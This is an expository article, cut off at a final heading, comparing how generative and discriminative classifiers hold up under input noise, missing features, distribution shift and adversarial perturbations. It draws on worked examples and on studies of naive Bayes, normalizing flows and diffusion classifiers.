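# Generative and Discriminative Classifiers Under Input Noise and Attack

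## The two kinds of classifier and how their decline is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in use today are discriminative, meaning they learn p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and then picks the class under which the input is most probable. The generative approach goes back at least to the discriminant analysis that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

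Many researchers have argued that generative classifiers lose accuracy more slowly than discriminative ones when the input is noisy, damaged or under attack. Some experiments support this, while others find no advantage or the reverse. The disagreement is partly real and partly due to studies using different definitions of "generative" and "more slowly".

### Bayes' rule and a small example

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

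p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The prior p(y) is the share of inputs that belong to class y. The denominator p(x) is the overall probability of the input, which is the sum of p(x|y) · p(y) over all classes. Since p(x) is the same for every class, a generative classifier only has to compare the products p(x|y) · p(y). If all classes are equally common, it can ignore the prior as well.

An invented mailbox holds 100 sorted messages, 40 spam and 60 legitimate. The word "prize" appears in 20 of the spam messages and 3 of the legitimate ones, and a new message contains it. A discriminative classifier estimates the probability of spam directly from the 23 messages with that word. Since 20 of them were spam, the probability is 20/23, or 0.87. A generative classifier starts with how often the word appears in each class, which is 50% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. Multiplying these rates by the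 priors gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for spam and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for legitimate mail, so the probability of spam is 0.20/0.23, which is also 0.87.

With a single word and complete counts, the two methods must agree. They differ when inputs have many features, because no mailbox holds examples of every combination and each method must fill the gaps with an assumption. Suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of the 40 spam messages and 30 of the 60 legitimate ones, and the next message contains both words, which no earlier message did. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, assumes that features occur independently within a class, so it multiplies their probabilities. Spam scores 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.010 and legitimate mail 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015, which makes the message legitimate with probability 0.6. Logistic regression, the usual discriminative counterpart, gives each word a weight, adds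 the weights and converts the sum to a probability. Because training adjusts all the weights together, it divides the weight between two words that always appear together, whereas naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice.

The generative calculation also gives the probability of the input itself, which logistic regression does not. The two scores add up to 0.025, so under this model only one message in forty should contain both words. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) points out that a discriminative classifier's probabilities always sum to 1, so an uncertain result looks the same whether the input fits both classes or neither. The values of p(x|y) can distinguish these cases.

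Ng and Jordan (2001) compared these two methods in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They found that logistic regression has lower error given enough data, but naive Bayes may reach its own, higher final error with far fewer examples. They studied the effect of training set size, not of noise in the inputs.

### Ways of modelling the input

Independence is a bad assumption for photographs, where each pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. Linear discriminant analysis, which descends from Fisher's method, does a little better by fitting a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud of points) to each class. Each class has its own centre, but all classes share one pattern of spread. Recent work uses neural networks, some of which can compute p(x|y) more exactly than others.

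A variational autoencoder represents each input by a set of hidden variables z, from which a network produces the input. Computing p(x|y) exactly would require summing over every possible z, which is infeasible. Training therefore maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood, log p(x|y). Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) turned such models into classifiers in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*. For each candidate class, a second network generates ten plausible values of z for the input. A weighted average over these values estimates p(x, y), the joint probability of input and label, and normalising the estimates across classes gives the prediction.

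Normalizing flows avoid the approximation. A flow is a network that maps every input x to a point z with the same number of dimensions, and can map z back to x without loss. If the model gives each class its own Gaussian in the space of z, then p(x|y) is the density of that Gaussian at z, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. Mackowiak and colleagues built such a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A flow trained only to maximise likelihood classifies poorly, so they added a second training term, with an adjustable weight, that rewards separating the classes. Accuracy rose from 67.3% at the lowest non-zero weight they tried to 76.3% at the highest, close to the 77.4% of ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. The model's description of the images got steadily worse as the weight increased. Adjusting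 the weight can therefore make such a classifier more generative or more discriminative.

Exact likelihoods also make it possible to compute the true p(y|x) for synthetic data. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trains one flow per class, freezes the flows and uses them to define the synthetic distribution, so Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) exactly for any input. The synthetic distribution may differ from that of the photographs the flows imitate.

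Autoregressive models, which include most language models, also give exact values. They cut the input into a sequence of pieces and predict each piece from those before it, so that

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, y)

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classify text with a model trained on texts that each start with a special class token. At test time, they run the text through the model once per class and choose the class token that makes the whole text most probable. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) do much the same for images with Parti, a Google model that generates a picture from a written prompt as a sequence of tokens.

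### The diffusion classifier

Much of the recent evidence on images comes from diffusion models, the technique behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. Training adds random noise to images and teaches a network to predict that noise, given the noisy image and a description of its content (a class number, or a phrase such as "a photo of a dog"). A correct description makes the noise easier to predict, and this is what a diffusion classifier exploits. Two groups published the method in the same month: Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. To classify an image x:

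1. Pick a noise level t at random and draw Gaussian noise ε.
2. Mix the noise into the image: x(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · ε, where a(t) falls from nearly 1 (an almost clean image) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as t grows.
3. For each class y, let the network predict the noise in x(t) with y as the description. Call the prediction ε̂(x(t), t, y) and record its squared distance from the true ε.
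4. Repeat with new noise levels and new noise, using the same draws for every class.
5. Average the errors for each class, giving noise level t the weight w(t), and choose the class with the smallest average.

In one line:

predicted class = argmin over y of E[ w(t) · ‖ε − ε̂(x(t), t, y)‖² ]

where E is the average over noise levels and noise draws. The justification is that the weighted error, with its sign reversed, is roughly the ELBO on log p(x|y) plus a constant that does not depend on the class. With equal priors, the smallest error therefore marks the class with the highest bound. It need not mark the class with the highest likelihood, since the gap between bound and likelihood may differ from class to class.

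The weights also depart from the textbook ELBO. Li and colleagues set them all to 1 to match the models' training, after finding that other choices hurt accuracy. Clark and Jaini measure the error on the reconstructed image instead of the noise, and use w(t) = exp(−7t) with t between 0 and 1, which gives more weight to low noise levels. They chose this function to approximate weights they had fitted on a single dataset. Such choices can affect robustness. Jaini and colleagues suggest that the same weighting may explain why Imagen did badly on images that keep only fine detail.

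Step 4 saves a great deal of computation. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog, Li and colleagues found that the error varied widely between noise draws, while the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" varied much less. Clark and Jaini report that shared noise cut the number of samples they needed about a hundredfold, and that discarding very unlikely classes early saved a further factor of eight to ten. The method was still slow. On 2023 hardware, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify a picture from a dataset of pet breeds and about 1,000 seconds for a picture from ImageNet, which has 1,000 candidate classes.

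A diffusion classifier routinely adds noise to its input, and its network is trained entirely on noisy images. Li, Kumar and Pathak raise the possibility that its resilience to corrupted images comes from this exposure to noise, or from the extra data used to train large pretrained models, and has little to do with Bayes' rule. That possibility makes it harder to credit the generative approach itself.

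### Pseudo-generative classifiers

Some models have a generative training objective but predict the label directly, without scoring the whole input under each label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, call them pseudo-generative. The simplest case is an autoregressive text model with the label moved from the start of the text to the end. The model still learns to predict every word, but it does so before it reaches the label, so it learns p(x), regardless of class, and then p(y|x). It needs one pass through the network to make a prediction, while the generative version needs one pass per class. Masked language models, which learn to fill in words hidden at random, are also pseudo-generative when used as classifiers. The user appends "The label is" and a blank to the text, and the model fills the blank.

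In theory, it doesn't matter whether the label comes before or after the text, because p(y) · p(x|y) and p(x) · p(y|x) are the same joint probability. A perfect model would give the same answer either way, but real models do not. When Li, Kumar and Pathak moved the label to the end in a classifier of toxic comments, it behaved almost exactly like an ordinary discriminative model. It is therefore worth checking what a paper's "generative" model does at test time. Kasa and colleagues count their text diffusion model as generative, although it too fills in a hidden label and never compares the probability of the text across classes.

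### What can go wrong with an input

A corruption is a change made without regard to the classifier, such as random noise, blur, fog or dropped words. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to corruption as an average, the probability that the classifier still gives the right label after a corruption drawn from those that occur in practice. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

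An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make one particular classifier err. Here the average gives way to a worst case. If f is the classifier, δ the change and b the limit on its size, the quantity of interest is

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Researchers compare robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated limit, with clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Nobody can try every δ, so a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input increases the classifier's error fastest. A defence may look strong only because it makes those gradients useless or misleading, a failure known as gradient masking. The usual check is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. A certified radius is better still, because a proof guarantees that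 the prediction stays the same within that distance of an input. The claim that generative classifiers resist attack depends on tests of this kind.

Distribution shift changes which inputs appear without altering the inputs themselves. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, very few of the blond people are men, so a model that should detect blond hair can do well by detecting gender. Gender is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Average accuracy hides this problem, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of test cases where the classifier does worst (here, probably blond men). In other cases the source of the data changes, as when a model is trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and then applied to slides from a fourth.

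The argument for generative classifiers is also easiest to follow in the case of shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that a discriminative model can fit most of its training examples using the shortcut alone, which leaves little error from which to learn the feature that matters. A generative model has to account for the whole input, so fitting the shortcut alone is not enough.

A classifier's robustness to one of these problems is weak evidence of its robustness to the others. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as corruptions and attacks, is at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts.

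Corrupted training data is a different problem from noisy test inputs. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, gave models wrong labels during training and found diffusion models fragile and classifiers resilient. With half the labels wrong on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a discriminative classifier fell from 95.3% to 85.4% accuracy, and on the full ImageNet a larger one lost nothing. For the diffusion model, the share of generated images that matched the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6%. However, Peng and Jin used the diffusion model only to generate images, which a separate network then classified. Even a perfect model of that training data would generate the wrong object half the time, because half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else. Used with Bayes' rule, the same model would still classify correctly, because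 pictures of cats would remain far more common under "cat" than under any other label. The experiment shows that bad labels can harm image generators, but it does not test how a diffusion classifier copes with a noisy input.

### What "degrades more slowly" can mean

Suppose that model A's accuracy falls from 95% on clean text to 75% when 40% of the words in each text are missing, that model B's falls from 80% to 70%, and that both decline linearly. These figures are invented, but the pattern is common.

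| Measure | Model A | Model B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 40% noise | 75% | 70% | A |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 10 points | B |
| Relative drop (share of clean accuracy lost) | 21% | 12.5% | B |
| Noise level at which a tenth of clean accuracy is gone | 19% | 32% | B |

B declines more slowly on three of the four measures but is still the worse classifier at 40% noise. If both accuracy lines continue, they cross at 60% noise, where both models are 65% accurate, and B is the better choice only beyond that point. Measuring the drop in accuracy also makes weak models look better, because they have less accuracy to lose, and a classifier that gives every input the same label shows no drop.

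Hendrycks and Dietterich found this problem in real networks. Their main score divides a model's errors on corrupted images by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the result over the types of corruption. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes fewer errors than AlexNet. A second score subtracts each model's error on clean images first, so it compares only how much corruption increases the errors. ResNet-50 scores 105% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Networks had become more accurate on corrupted images over the years, but corruption still increased their errors at least as much.

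Studies of generative classifiers also use different measures. Kasa and colleagues report the noise level at which a text classifier's F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) has fallen 10% from its peak. Two models can therefore get the same result even if one is far more accurate at every noise level. Jaini and colleagues report plain accuracy on altered images, which depends on both a model's resilience and its general ability.

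Taori and colleagues try to separate the two with what they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the altered one, and β is a curve, fitted to many ordinary models, that predicts altered accuracy from standard accuracy. An ordinary model scores about zero. In the invented example, B's 70% is impressive if other models with 80% clean accuracy usually fall to 60% under the same noise, but slightly low if they usually fall to 72%. A useless model can still have a positive score, so Taori and colleagues also check whether a robustness technique raises altered accuracy in absolute terms. In a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations scored an average of 6.7 points above the accuracy the curve predicted, yet for ResNet-50 models the same training lowered accuracy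 on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that when models are trained on different data, their measured effective robustness can change drastically with the choice of standard test set. This matters particularly for diffusion classifiers, since a text-to-image model trained on pictures from across the web may be compared with a classifier trained only on ImageNet. Kasa and colleagues, working on text, and Li, Kumar and Pathak, working on both text and images, avoid the problem by training every model from scratch on the same examples.

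## What mathematical analysis says about when modelling the input should help

If a generative model describes the distribution of every class exactly, Bayes' rule turns it into the true p(y|x), which is also what a perfect discriminative model outputs. The two classifiers then agree on every input that the training distribution can produce, including noisy inputs and ones that an attacker has altered. They can differ only on inputs where p(x) is zero, because p(y|x) is undefined there and a discriminative model may output anything.

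Modelling the input does not by itself make a classifier robust. Generative and discriminative classifiers may differ because they generalise differently from limited data, because the model of the input is wrong, as naive Bayes is when words depend on each other, or because the calculation is approximate, as with the ELBO. They may also differ because the user knows something about the noise that only one kind of model can use. This knowledge gives the generative approach its clearest advantage.

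### Building known noise into the model

Two classes, A and B, are equally common, and each input has a rough feature and a precise one. Both features average +1 in class A and −1 in class B. Within each class they are independent and Gaussian, with variance 1 for the rough feature and 0.01 for the precise one.

For a Gaussian feature x with means +m and −m and variance v, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 2mx/v. The feature's weight is therefore 2m/v, which is 2 for the rough feature and 200 for the precise one. In other words, the best rule computes

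rough + 100 × precise

and picks class A if the result is positive. For inputs from class A, this sum has mean 101 and variance 1 + 100² × 0.01 = 101. The mean lies about ten standard deviations above zero, so the rule almost never errs. Given unlimited data, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression both arrive at it.

Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each feature at test time leaves the mean of the sum at 101 but raises its variance to 2 + 100² × 1.01 = 10,102, and accuracy drops to about 84.3%. The drop is the same for both classifiers because they use the same rule, which still relies almost entirely on the feature that was precise before the noise was added.

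A generative model stores the means and variances separately. Independent noise adds its variance to that of each feature, so a user who knows the noise variance can replace the stored variances of 1 and 0.01 with 2 and 1.01. The weights become 2/2 = 1 and 2/1.01 = 1.98, and accuracy rises without retraining to about 88.9%, the highest any classifier can achieve on these noisy inputs.

Logistic regression cannot make this correction because it stores only the weights, which do not contain enough information. A weight of 200 could come from a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, or from a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.1. With the added noise, the right new weight would be 1.98 in the first case and 18.2 in the second. However, logistic regression would also reach 88.9% if retrained on inputs with the same noise. The generative model's advantage is avoiding this retraining, which matters most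 when the noise changes from one input to the next.

The table compares three rules for this example. The last column gives the smallest change that moves an input from the centre of its class across the boundary, which is a simple measure of resistance to attack.

| Rule | Rough : precise weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Change needed at class centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 1 : 100 | nearly 100% | 84.3% | 1.01 |
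| Best for noisy inputs | 1 : 1.98 | 99.8% | 88.9% | 1.34 |
| Equal weights | 1 : 1 | 97.7% | 87.5% | 1.41 |

A generative model that wrongly assumed both features had the same variance would give them equal weights. This model describes the inputs badly and loses some accuracy on clean inputs, but it beats the exact model under noise and is the hardest of the three to attack. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights would learn much the same rule. Robustness is therefore not evidence that a classifier models its inputs well.

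The correction also has to match the noise. If only the rough feature is noisy but the user corrects for noise in both features, accuracy is 98.2%, while the uncorrected rule would still be almost perfect. An attacker's change is even harder to correct for, because it has no fixed variance to add.

A neural network usually has no simple formula for the correction, so the user would have to average over every clean image that could have produced the noisy one. Diffusion models partly avoid this problem because they learn from noisy images. Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, train a single network to model the joint probability of a class label and a noisy image over a range of noise levels. In principle, such a model needs no correction for Gaussian noise, but it would not have learned about blur or fog.

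### Missing features

A missing feature is the extreme case of a noisy one. Suppose that part of a message in the invented mailbox is lost, so that we know it contains "prize" but not whether it contains "meeting". Naive Bayes can sum over the two possibilities. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.20 for spam and 0.6 × 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.03 for legitimate mail. The unknown word drops out, and the probability of spam is 0.87, the same as with "prize" alone.

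Logistic regression needs a value for every feature. If the text that might contain "meeting" is lost, entering "absent" for that word would count as evidence of spam, since legitimate messages often contain it. With the mailbox's figures, a message with "prize" and without "meeting" is spam with probability 0.93, so losing the text would make the message look more suspicious.

Ahmad and Tresp, in *Some Solutions to the Missing Feature Problem in Vision*, give the general formula:

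p(y | known) = ∫ p(y | known, unknown) · p(unknown | known) d(unknown)

A discriminative network can supply the first factor under the integral, but it does not learn the second, which describes how the inputs are distributed. A discriminative classifier therefore also needs a model of the input to handle missing features correctly. Replacing a missing feature with its average value can fail badly. In one of Ahmad and Tresp's illustrations, three classes are possible given the known feature, and they lie side by side along the unknown one. The average value falls in the middle class, so the classifier chooses that class with near certainty, although all three may be equally likely.

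Ahmad and Tresp tested this on seven hand gestures, using the positions of the five fingertips (ten numbers) as input. With complete inputs, an ordinary neural network classified 93.3% of the test cases correctly and a network of Gaussian units 91.4%. Clustering had placed the Gaussian units where the training examples lay, so together they also described the distribution of the inputs. When features were missing, this network did consistently better than the others. With half missing, its top two choices included the correct gesture 90% of the time. For the ordinary network, the researchers had to assume that every value of a missing feature was equally likely, and it did worse. In a second Gaussian network, the units had moved during training to improve classification and no longer had to match the inputs. It also did worse, so the advantage came from describing the input distribution rather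 than from using Gaussian units.

The better network was only partly generative, since its output weights were trained on the labels. Ahmad and Tresp suggest going further and pairing a separate model of the inputs with whichever classifier works best. The alternative is to train a discriminative network on incomplete examples, but ten features can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, and each additional feature doubles that number.

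In *Handling Missing and Unreliable Information in Speech Recognition*, Green, Barker and colleagues (2001) apply the same approach to noisy speech. In their view, its main advantage is that it assumes little about the background noise.

### Features that carry no information

Most of a photograph has little to do with its label, but a generative classifier has to model all of it. The irrelevant part does not affect the classification if the probabilities are exact. Let r be the relevant features and s the rest, and suppose s has the same distribution in both classes once r is known. Then p(r, s|y) = p(r|y) · p(s|r), and the factor p(s|r) cancels when the classifier compares the classes.

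s can help classification even if its distribution, taken by itself, is the same in both classes. For example, a second microphone that picks up only background noise carries no information by itself about which word a person spoke, but if the main recording contains the same noise, subtracting it makes the word clearer.

In practice the distributions are estimated, so the irrelevant factors no longer cancel exactly. Suppose one informative feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1, which gives 84.1% accuracy by itself. All other features are noise with variance 1. A classifier estimates the class means from 50 examples of each class and treats the features as independent. For a noise feature the true means are equal, but the estimates typically differ by about 0.2, and the classifier uses this difference as a weight. One such error has almost no effect on accuracy,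 but with 100 noise features accuracy falls to about 76%, with 1,000 to 62%, and with 10,000 to 54%.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove a general version of this for two Gaussian classes when the number of features d is much larger than the number of training examples n. In the worst case, the error of the same kind of independence rule approaches 50%, even if someone who knew the true means could classify perfectly. Avoiding this requires the squared distance between the class centres, measured in standard deviations, to grow roughly in proportion to √(d/n). They propose testing each feature separately and keeping only those that differ clearly between the classes.

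This is a disadvantage for a simple generative classifier, but logistic regression also has to estimate a weight for every irrelevant feature, and the theorem does not establish which is affected more. Li, Kumar and Pathak compare the two in simulations with one informative feature, one misleading feature and many noise features.

Deep generative models have a related problem, which Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in terms of data compression in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. The higher the probability a model assigns to an image, the fewer bits it needs to store it. Knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and their models need roughly 3.5 bits for each, or more than 10,000 bits for the whole image. Training for likelihood alone therefore gives a model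 very little reward for using the label. This helps explain why Mackowiak and colleagues had to add a separate classification term when training their flow.

By the same arithmetic, a lead of about 20 bits over every other class gives 99.999% confidence in one of ten classes. An error of that size is tiny compared with the description of the whole image, but it can erase the lead unless it is the same for every class. If the ELBO falls short of the true log-likelihood by 100 bits for "cat" and 110 bits for "dog", the 10-bit difference makes "dog" look about 1,000 times less probable, relative to "cat", than it should.

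### Learning from fewer examples

The most cited theoretical result in favour of generative classifiers is about limited data. Ng and Jordan compare naive Bayes and logistic regression when both draw a straight boundary between two classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best straight boundary (their proof uses a version that directly minimises the number of training errors), so naive Bayes can at best match it.

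With less data, the order may reverse. Logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the number of features, to get close to its final error, while naive Bayes may need only about log d. Naive Bayes estimates each feature separately by counting, and the chance that any one count is badly off falls exponentially with the number of examples. Doubling the number of features therefore requires only a fixed number of extra examples to keep all the counts accurate.

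Even when the counts are accurate, their small errors can add up over all the features, as they did with the noise features above. The proof therefore also requires that few inputs lie close to the boundary. This holds, for example, if a fixed share of the features is informative and the features are independent within each class, because the evidence then grows as fast as the errors. In Fan and Fan's setting, only a handful of features among thousands may be informative. Their classifier can then fail even with far more than log d examples, so the two results do not conflict.

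Ng and Jordan also ran both methods on 15 small datasets and often found that naive Bayes did better with little training data and logistic regression did better with more. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, repeated the experiments and were less convinced. They found this crossover in all eight datasets with continuous features, but in only three of the seven with discrete features. When they dropped the independence assumption and used linear discriminant analysis that allows correlated features, the crossover appeared in six of the eight continuous datasets.

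Xue and Titterington's simulations are more informative, because the true distributions are known. When the data matched the generative model's assumptions, that model was at least as good as logistic regression at every training set size they tried, so there was no crossover. When the data were far from Gaussian, logistic regression was generally better, especially with larger training sets, and there was no convincing sign that the generative model learned faster. They conclude that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(y|x) or of p(x, y). This seems right, but it doesn't help much in choosing a classifier for photographs.

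Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, prove that the difference between log d and d also holds for more than two classes. They analyse logistic regression with its usual training loss, and again assume that a fixed share of the features distinguishes any two classes. They also applied both methods to features from seven pretrained vision networks, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster every time, but with small training sets it was more accurate than logistic regression in only about half of the cases, mostly those where the network had been trained with labels or captions. Because naive Bayes models the output of a neural network here, the experiment provides little evidence about generative models of the images themselves.

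Thiry and Guth put the trade-off in a form that also covers neural networks. For n training examples, the expected error is approximately

b + v/(2n)

where b is the error that remains with unlimited data and v measures how much data the model needs. The discriminative version of a model never has the larger b. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the generative version never has the larger v. Thiry and Guth illustrate the trade-off with b = 5 and v = 20 for a generative model and b = 1 and v = 100 for a discriminative one. With these values the formula gives equal errors at ten examples, and the discriminative model is better from then on.

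They argue that simple models are usually wrong enough for b to determine which approach does better, which would explain why researchers long preferred discriminative classifiers. Large neural networks can fit almost anything, so v should matter more and the generative approach should do better. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because the formula holds only for large n. Thiry and Guth note that the terms it leaves out could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for images the formula might require more data than anyone will ever collect.

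These results all concern error on test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they apply to noisy inputs when the training inputs contain the same noise. In that case, a generative classifier may need fewer noisy examples. If the noise appears only at test time, learning faster may not help. In the example with the rough and the precise feature, more data leads both classifiers to the 1 : 100 rule, which does worst of the three once the noise is present.

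### Attacks on a nearly perfect model

A generative classifier may be harder for an attacker to fool than a model that relies on a few features, because it has to account for the whole input. Manipulated inputs should also have a low probability p(x) under the model, so the user can reject any input whose p(x) falls below some threshold.

Thiry and Guth offer a further argument based on the gradient that attackers follow. Let x be an image with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write D(x) for the best estimate of the clean image, and D(x, y) for the best estimate given that the class is y. A classical identity links these estimates to probabilities:

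gradient of log p(x) = (D(x) − x) / σ²

and the same holds for p(x|y) and D(x, y). By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x) equals log p(x|y) − log p(x) plus a constant, so subtracting one identity from the other gives

gradient of log p(y|x) = (D(x, y) − D(x)) / σ²

The attacker's gradient is therefore the change in the denoised image when the class label changes, divided by the noise variance. If the denoiser mostly ignores a label that doesn't fit the image, this gradient is small. Thiry and Guth conclude that denoising training directly restrains these gradients. But a perfect denoiser reproduces the true gradient, which can be large. In the two-feature example, the log odds between the classes change by 200 for each unit of the precise feature, however good the model is.

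Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier cannot guarantee that attacks will be detected through p(x). They measure how close the model is to the data by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They require it to be small in both directions because its value depends on which distribution comes first.

An undetectable attack must end at a point where the model is confidently wrong and also considers the input probable. A good model has very few such points, but in many dimensions they can still be close to a large share of all inputs. This is because nearly all of a ball's volume lies just below its surface, so enlarging a region even slightly can multiply its volume enormously. This refutes the intuition that few inputs should be at risk when an attacker can make only small changes.

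Their counterexample has two equally common classes in d dimensions, and it uses a ball of radius 1 around the origin:

1. A small fraction λ₁ of class 0 lies inside the ball, spread evenly. The rest lies in a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ.
2. A much smaller fraction λ₂ of class 1 also lies inside the ball. The rest is far away, between radius 2 and radius 3.
3. The model describes class 1 perfectly. For class 0 it makes one simplification, spreading the whole class evenly over the ball and the shell together.

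The simplification looks harmless, because the shell has almost all of the volume and also contains almost all of class 0. But the model now puts only a fraction 1/(1 + Δ)^d of class 0 inside the ball, which in high dimensions is far less than λ₁ and even far less than λ₂. Inside the ball, the true probability of class 0 is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is close to 1. The model's probability is

1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d)

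which is close to 0. The attacker takes an input of class 0 from the shell and moves it inwards by at most Δ, into the ball. The correct label is still 0, but the model confidently chooses 1. The model's p(x) does not fall, so a threshold on it cannot catch the attack.

For example, if d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 1/5,000 and λ₂ is about a hundredth of λ₁, both divergences are below 0.004. The model's clean accuracy is about 99.99%. It errs only on the few members of class 0 that lie inside the ball, where it gives class 0 a probability of about 0.3% instead of the true 99%. But an attacker can flip the prediction for nearly every input of class 0, or almost half of all inputs, by moving each input no further than 0.1, so robust accuracy is about 50%.

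The full theorem is that, with enough dimensions, such a case exists however close the model must be to the data, however small the attacker's change and however confident the classifier. More than a third of inputs then have an undetectable adversarial version nearby. The dimension matters because λ₁ must lie between two bounds. It must exceed one that shrinks exponentially with d, so that the model is confidently wrong inside the ball, and stay below one that shrinks only in proportion to 1/d, so that the model stays close to the data. When d is large enough, the first bound is below the second, so a suitable λ₁ exists.

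The exact model would classify all of these attacked inputs correctly. A proof that an optimal diffusion classifier resists attack therefore may not hold for a trained one, even one that is very close to optimal.

However, the theorem shows only that bad cases exist, and nobody has shown that photographs are arranged like this ball and shell. The theorem also does not favour discriminative classifiers. A discriminative classifier that output the same p(y|x) as the model in the counterexample would also be nearly perfect on clean inputs and vulnerable to the same attack. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the construction depends on the geometry of the data and not on how the model learns, and they leave open whether the model or the data causes such failures.

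## Studies of naive Bayes, spam filters and speech recognisers

Researchers compared classifiers on noisy data long before deep generative models existed. They tested generative models such as naive Bayes and mixtures of Gaussians on email, recorded speech and small tables of measurements. These models withstood some kinds of noise better than discriminative classifiers did, and other kinds worse. In speech recognition, they did well only when engineers adjusted them for the noise.

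### Random errors in tables of measurements

Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010), in *A study of the effect of different types of noise...*, compared naive Bayes with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training example) and a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes). They used 13 small two-class datasets with four to nine numerical features. They added noise by replacing 10% or 50% of each feature's values with random values from its range, in the training inputs, the test inputs or both. In separate runs, they corrupted the training labels instead.

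Naive Bayes did best overall, with an average rank of 1.99 over eleven combinations of noise, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Nearest neighbour followed with 2.39, the tree with 2.56 and the support vector machine with 3.05. The ranks use the geometric mean of a classifier's accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that always chooses the larger class scores zero.

This ranking is weak evidence of resilience, because naive Bayes already ranked first on clean data. Only two of the eleven combinations had noise in the test inputs alone, and in the harsher one the decision tree overtook naive Bayes. With half of the test values overwritten, the average score of naive Bayes fell from 77.9% to 52.7%, the largest drop of the four classifiers, while the tree's fell from 80.2% to 61.4%. The support vector machine had the smallest drop, from 60.6% to 45.1%, but it had scored zero on three datasets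 before any noise was added.

The worst case for naive Bayes was a dataset in which one species of iris had to be told apart from two others, where its score fell from 100% to 44.2%. This was probably because it fitted a narrow Gaussian to some feature of one class. A Gaussian's density six standard deviations from its centre is about 65 million times lower than at its peak, so a single overwritten value can rule out the correct class whatever the values of the other features. When the training inputs contained the same noise, which would have widened the Gaussians, naive Bayes scored 80.7%. But on one of the thyroid datasets, noisy training inputs lowered its score on noisy test inputs from 64.9% to 37.2%.

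Wrong training labels harmed the accuracy of naive Bayes much less than that of a support vector machine. Nettleton and colleagues mislabelled about half of the larger class in a breast cancer dataset during training. Naive Bayes still scored 96.3% on clean test cases, while the support vector machine dropped from 96.7% to 28.9%. When they instead added noise to half of the test values, the support vector machine scored 84.2% and naive Bayes scored 74.9%. The study did not include logistic regression, so its results cannot separate the effect of generative training from the effects of other differences between the methods.

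### Spreading the weight over many features

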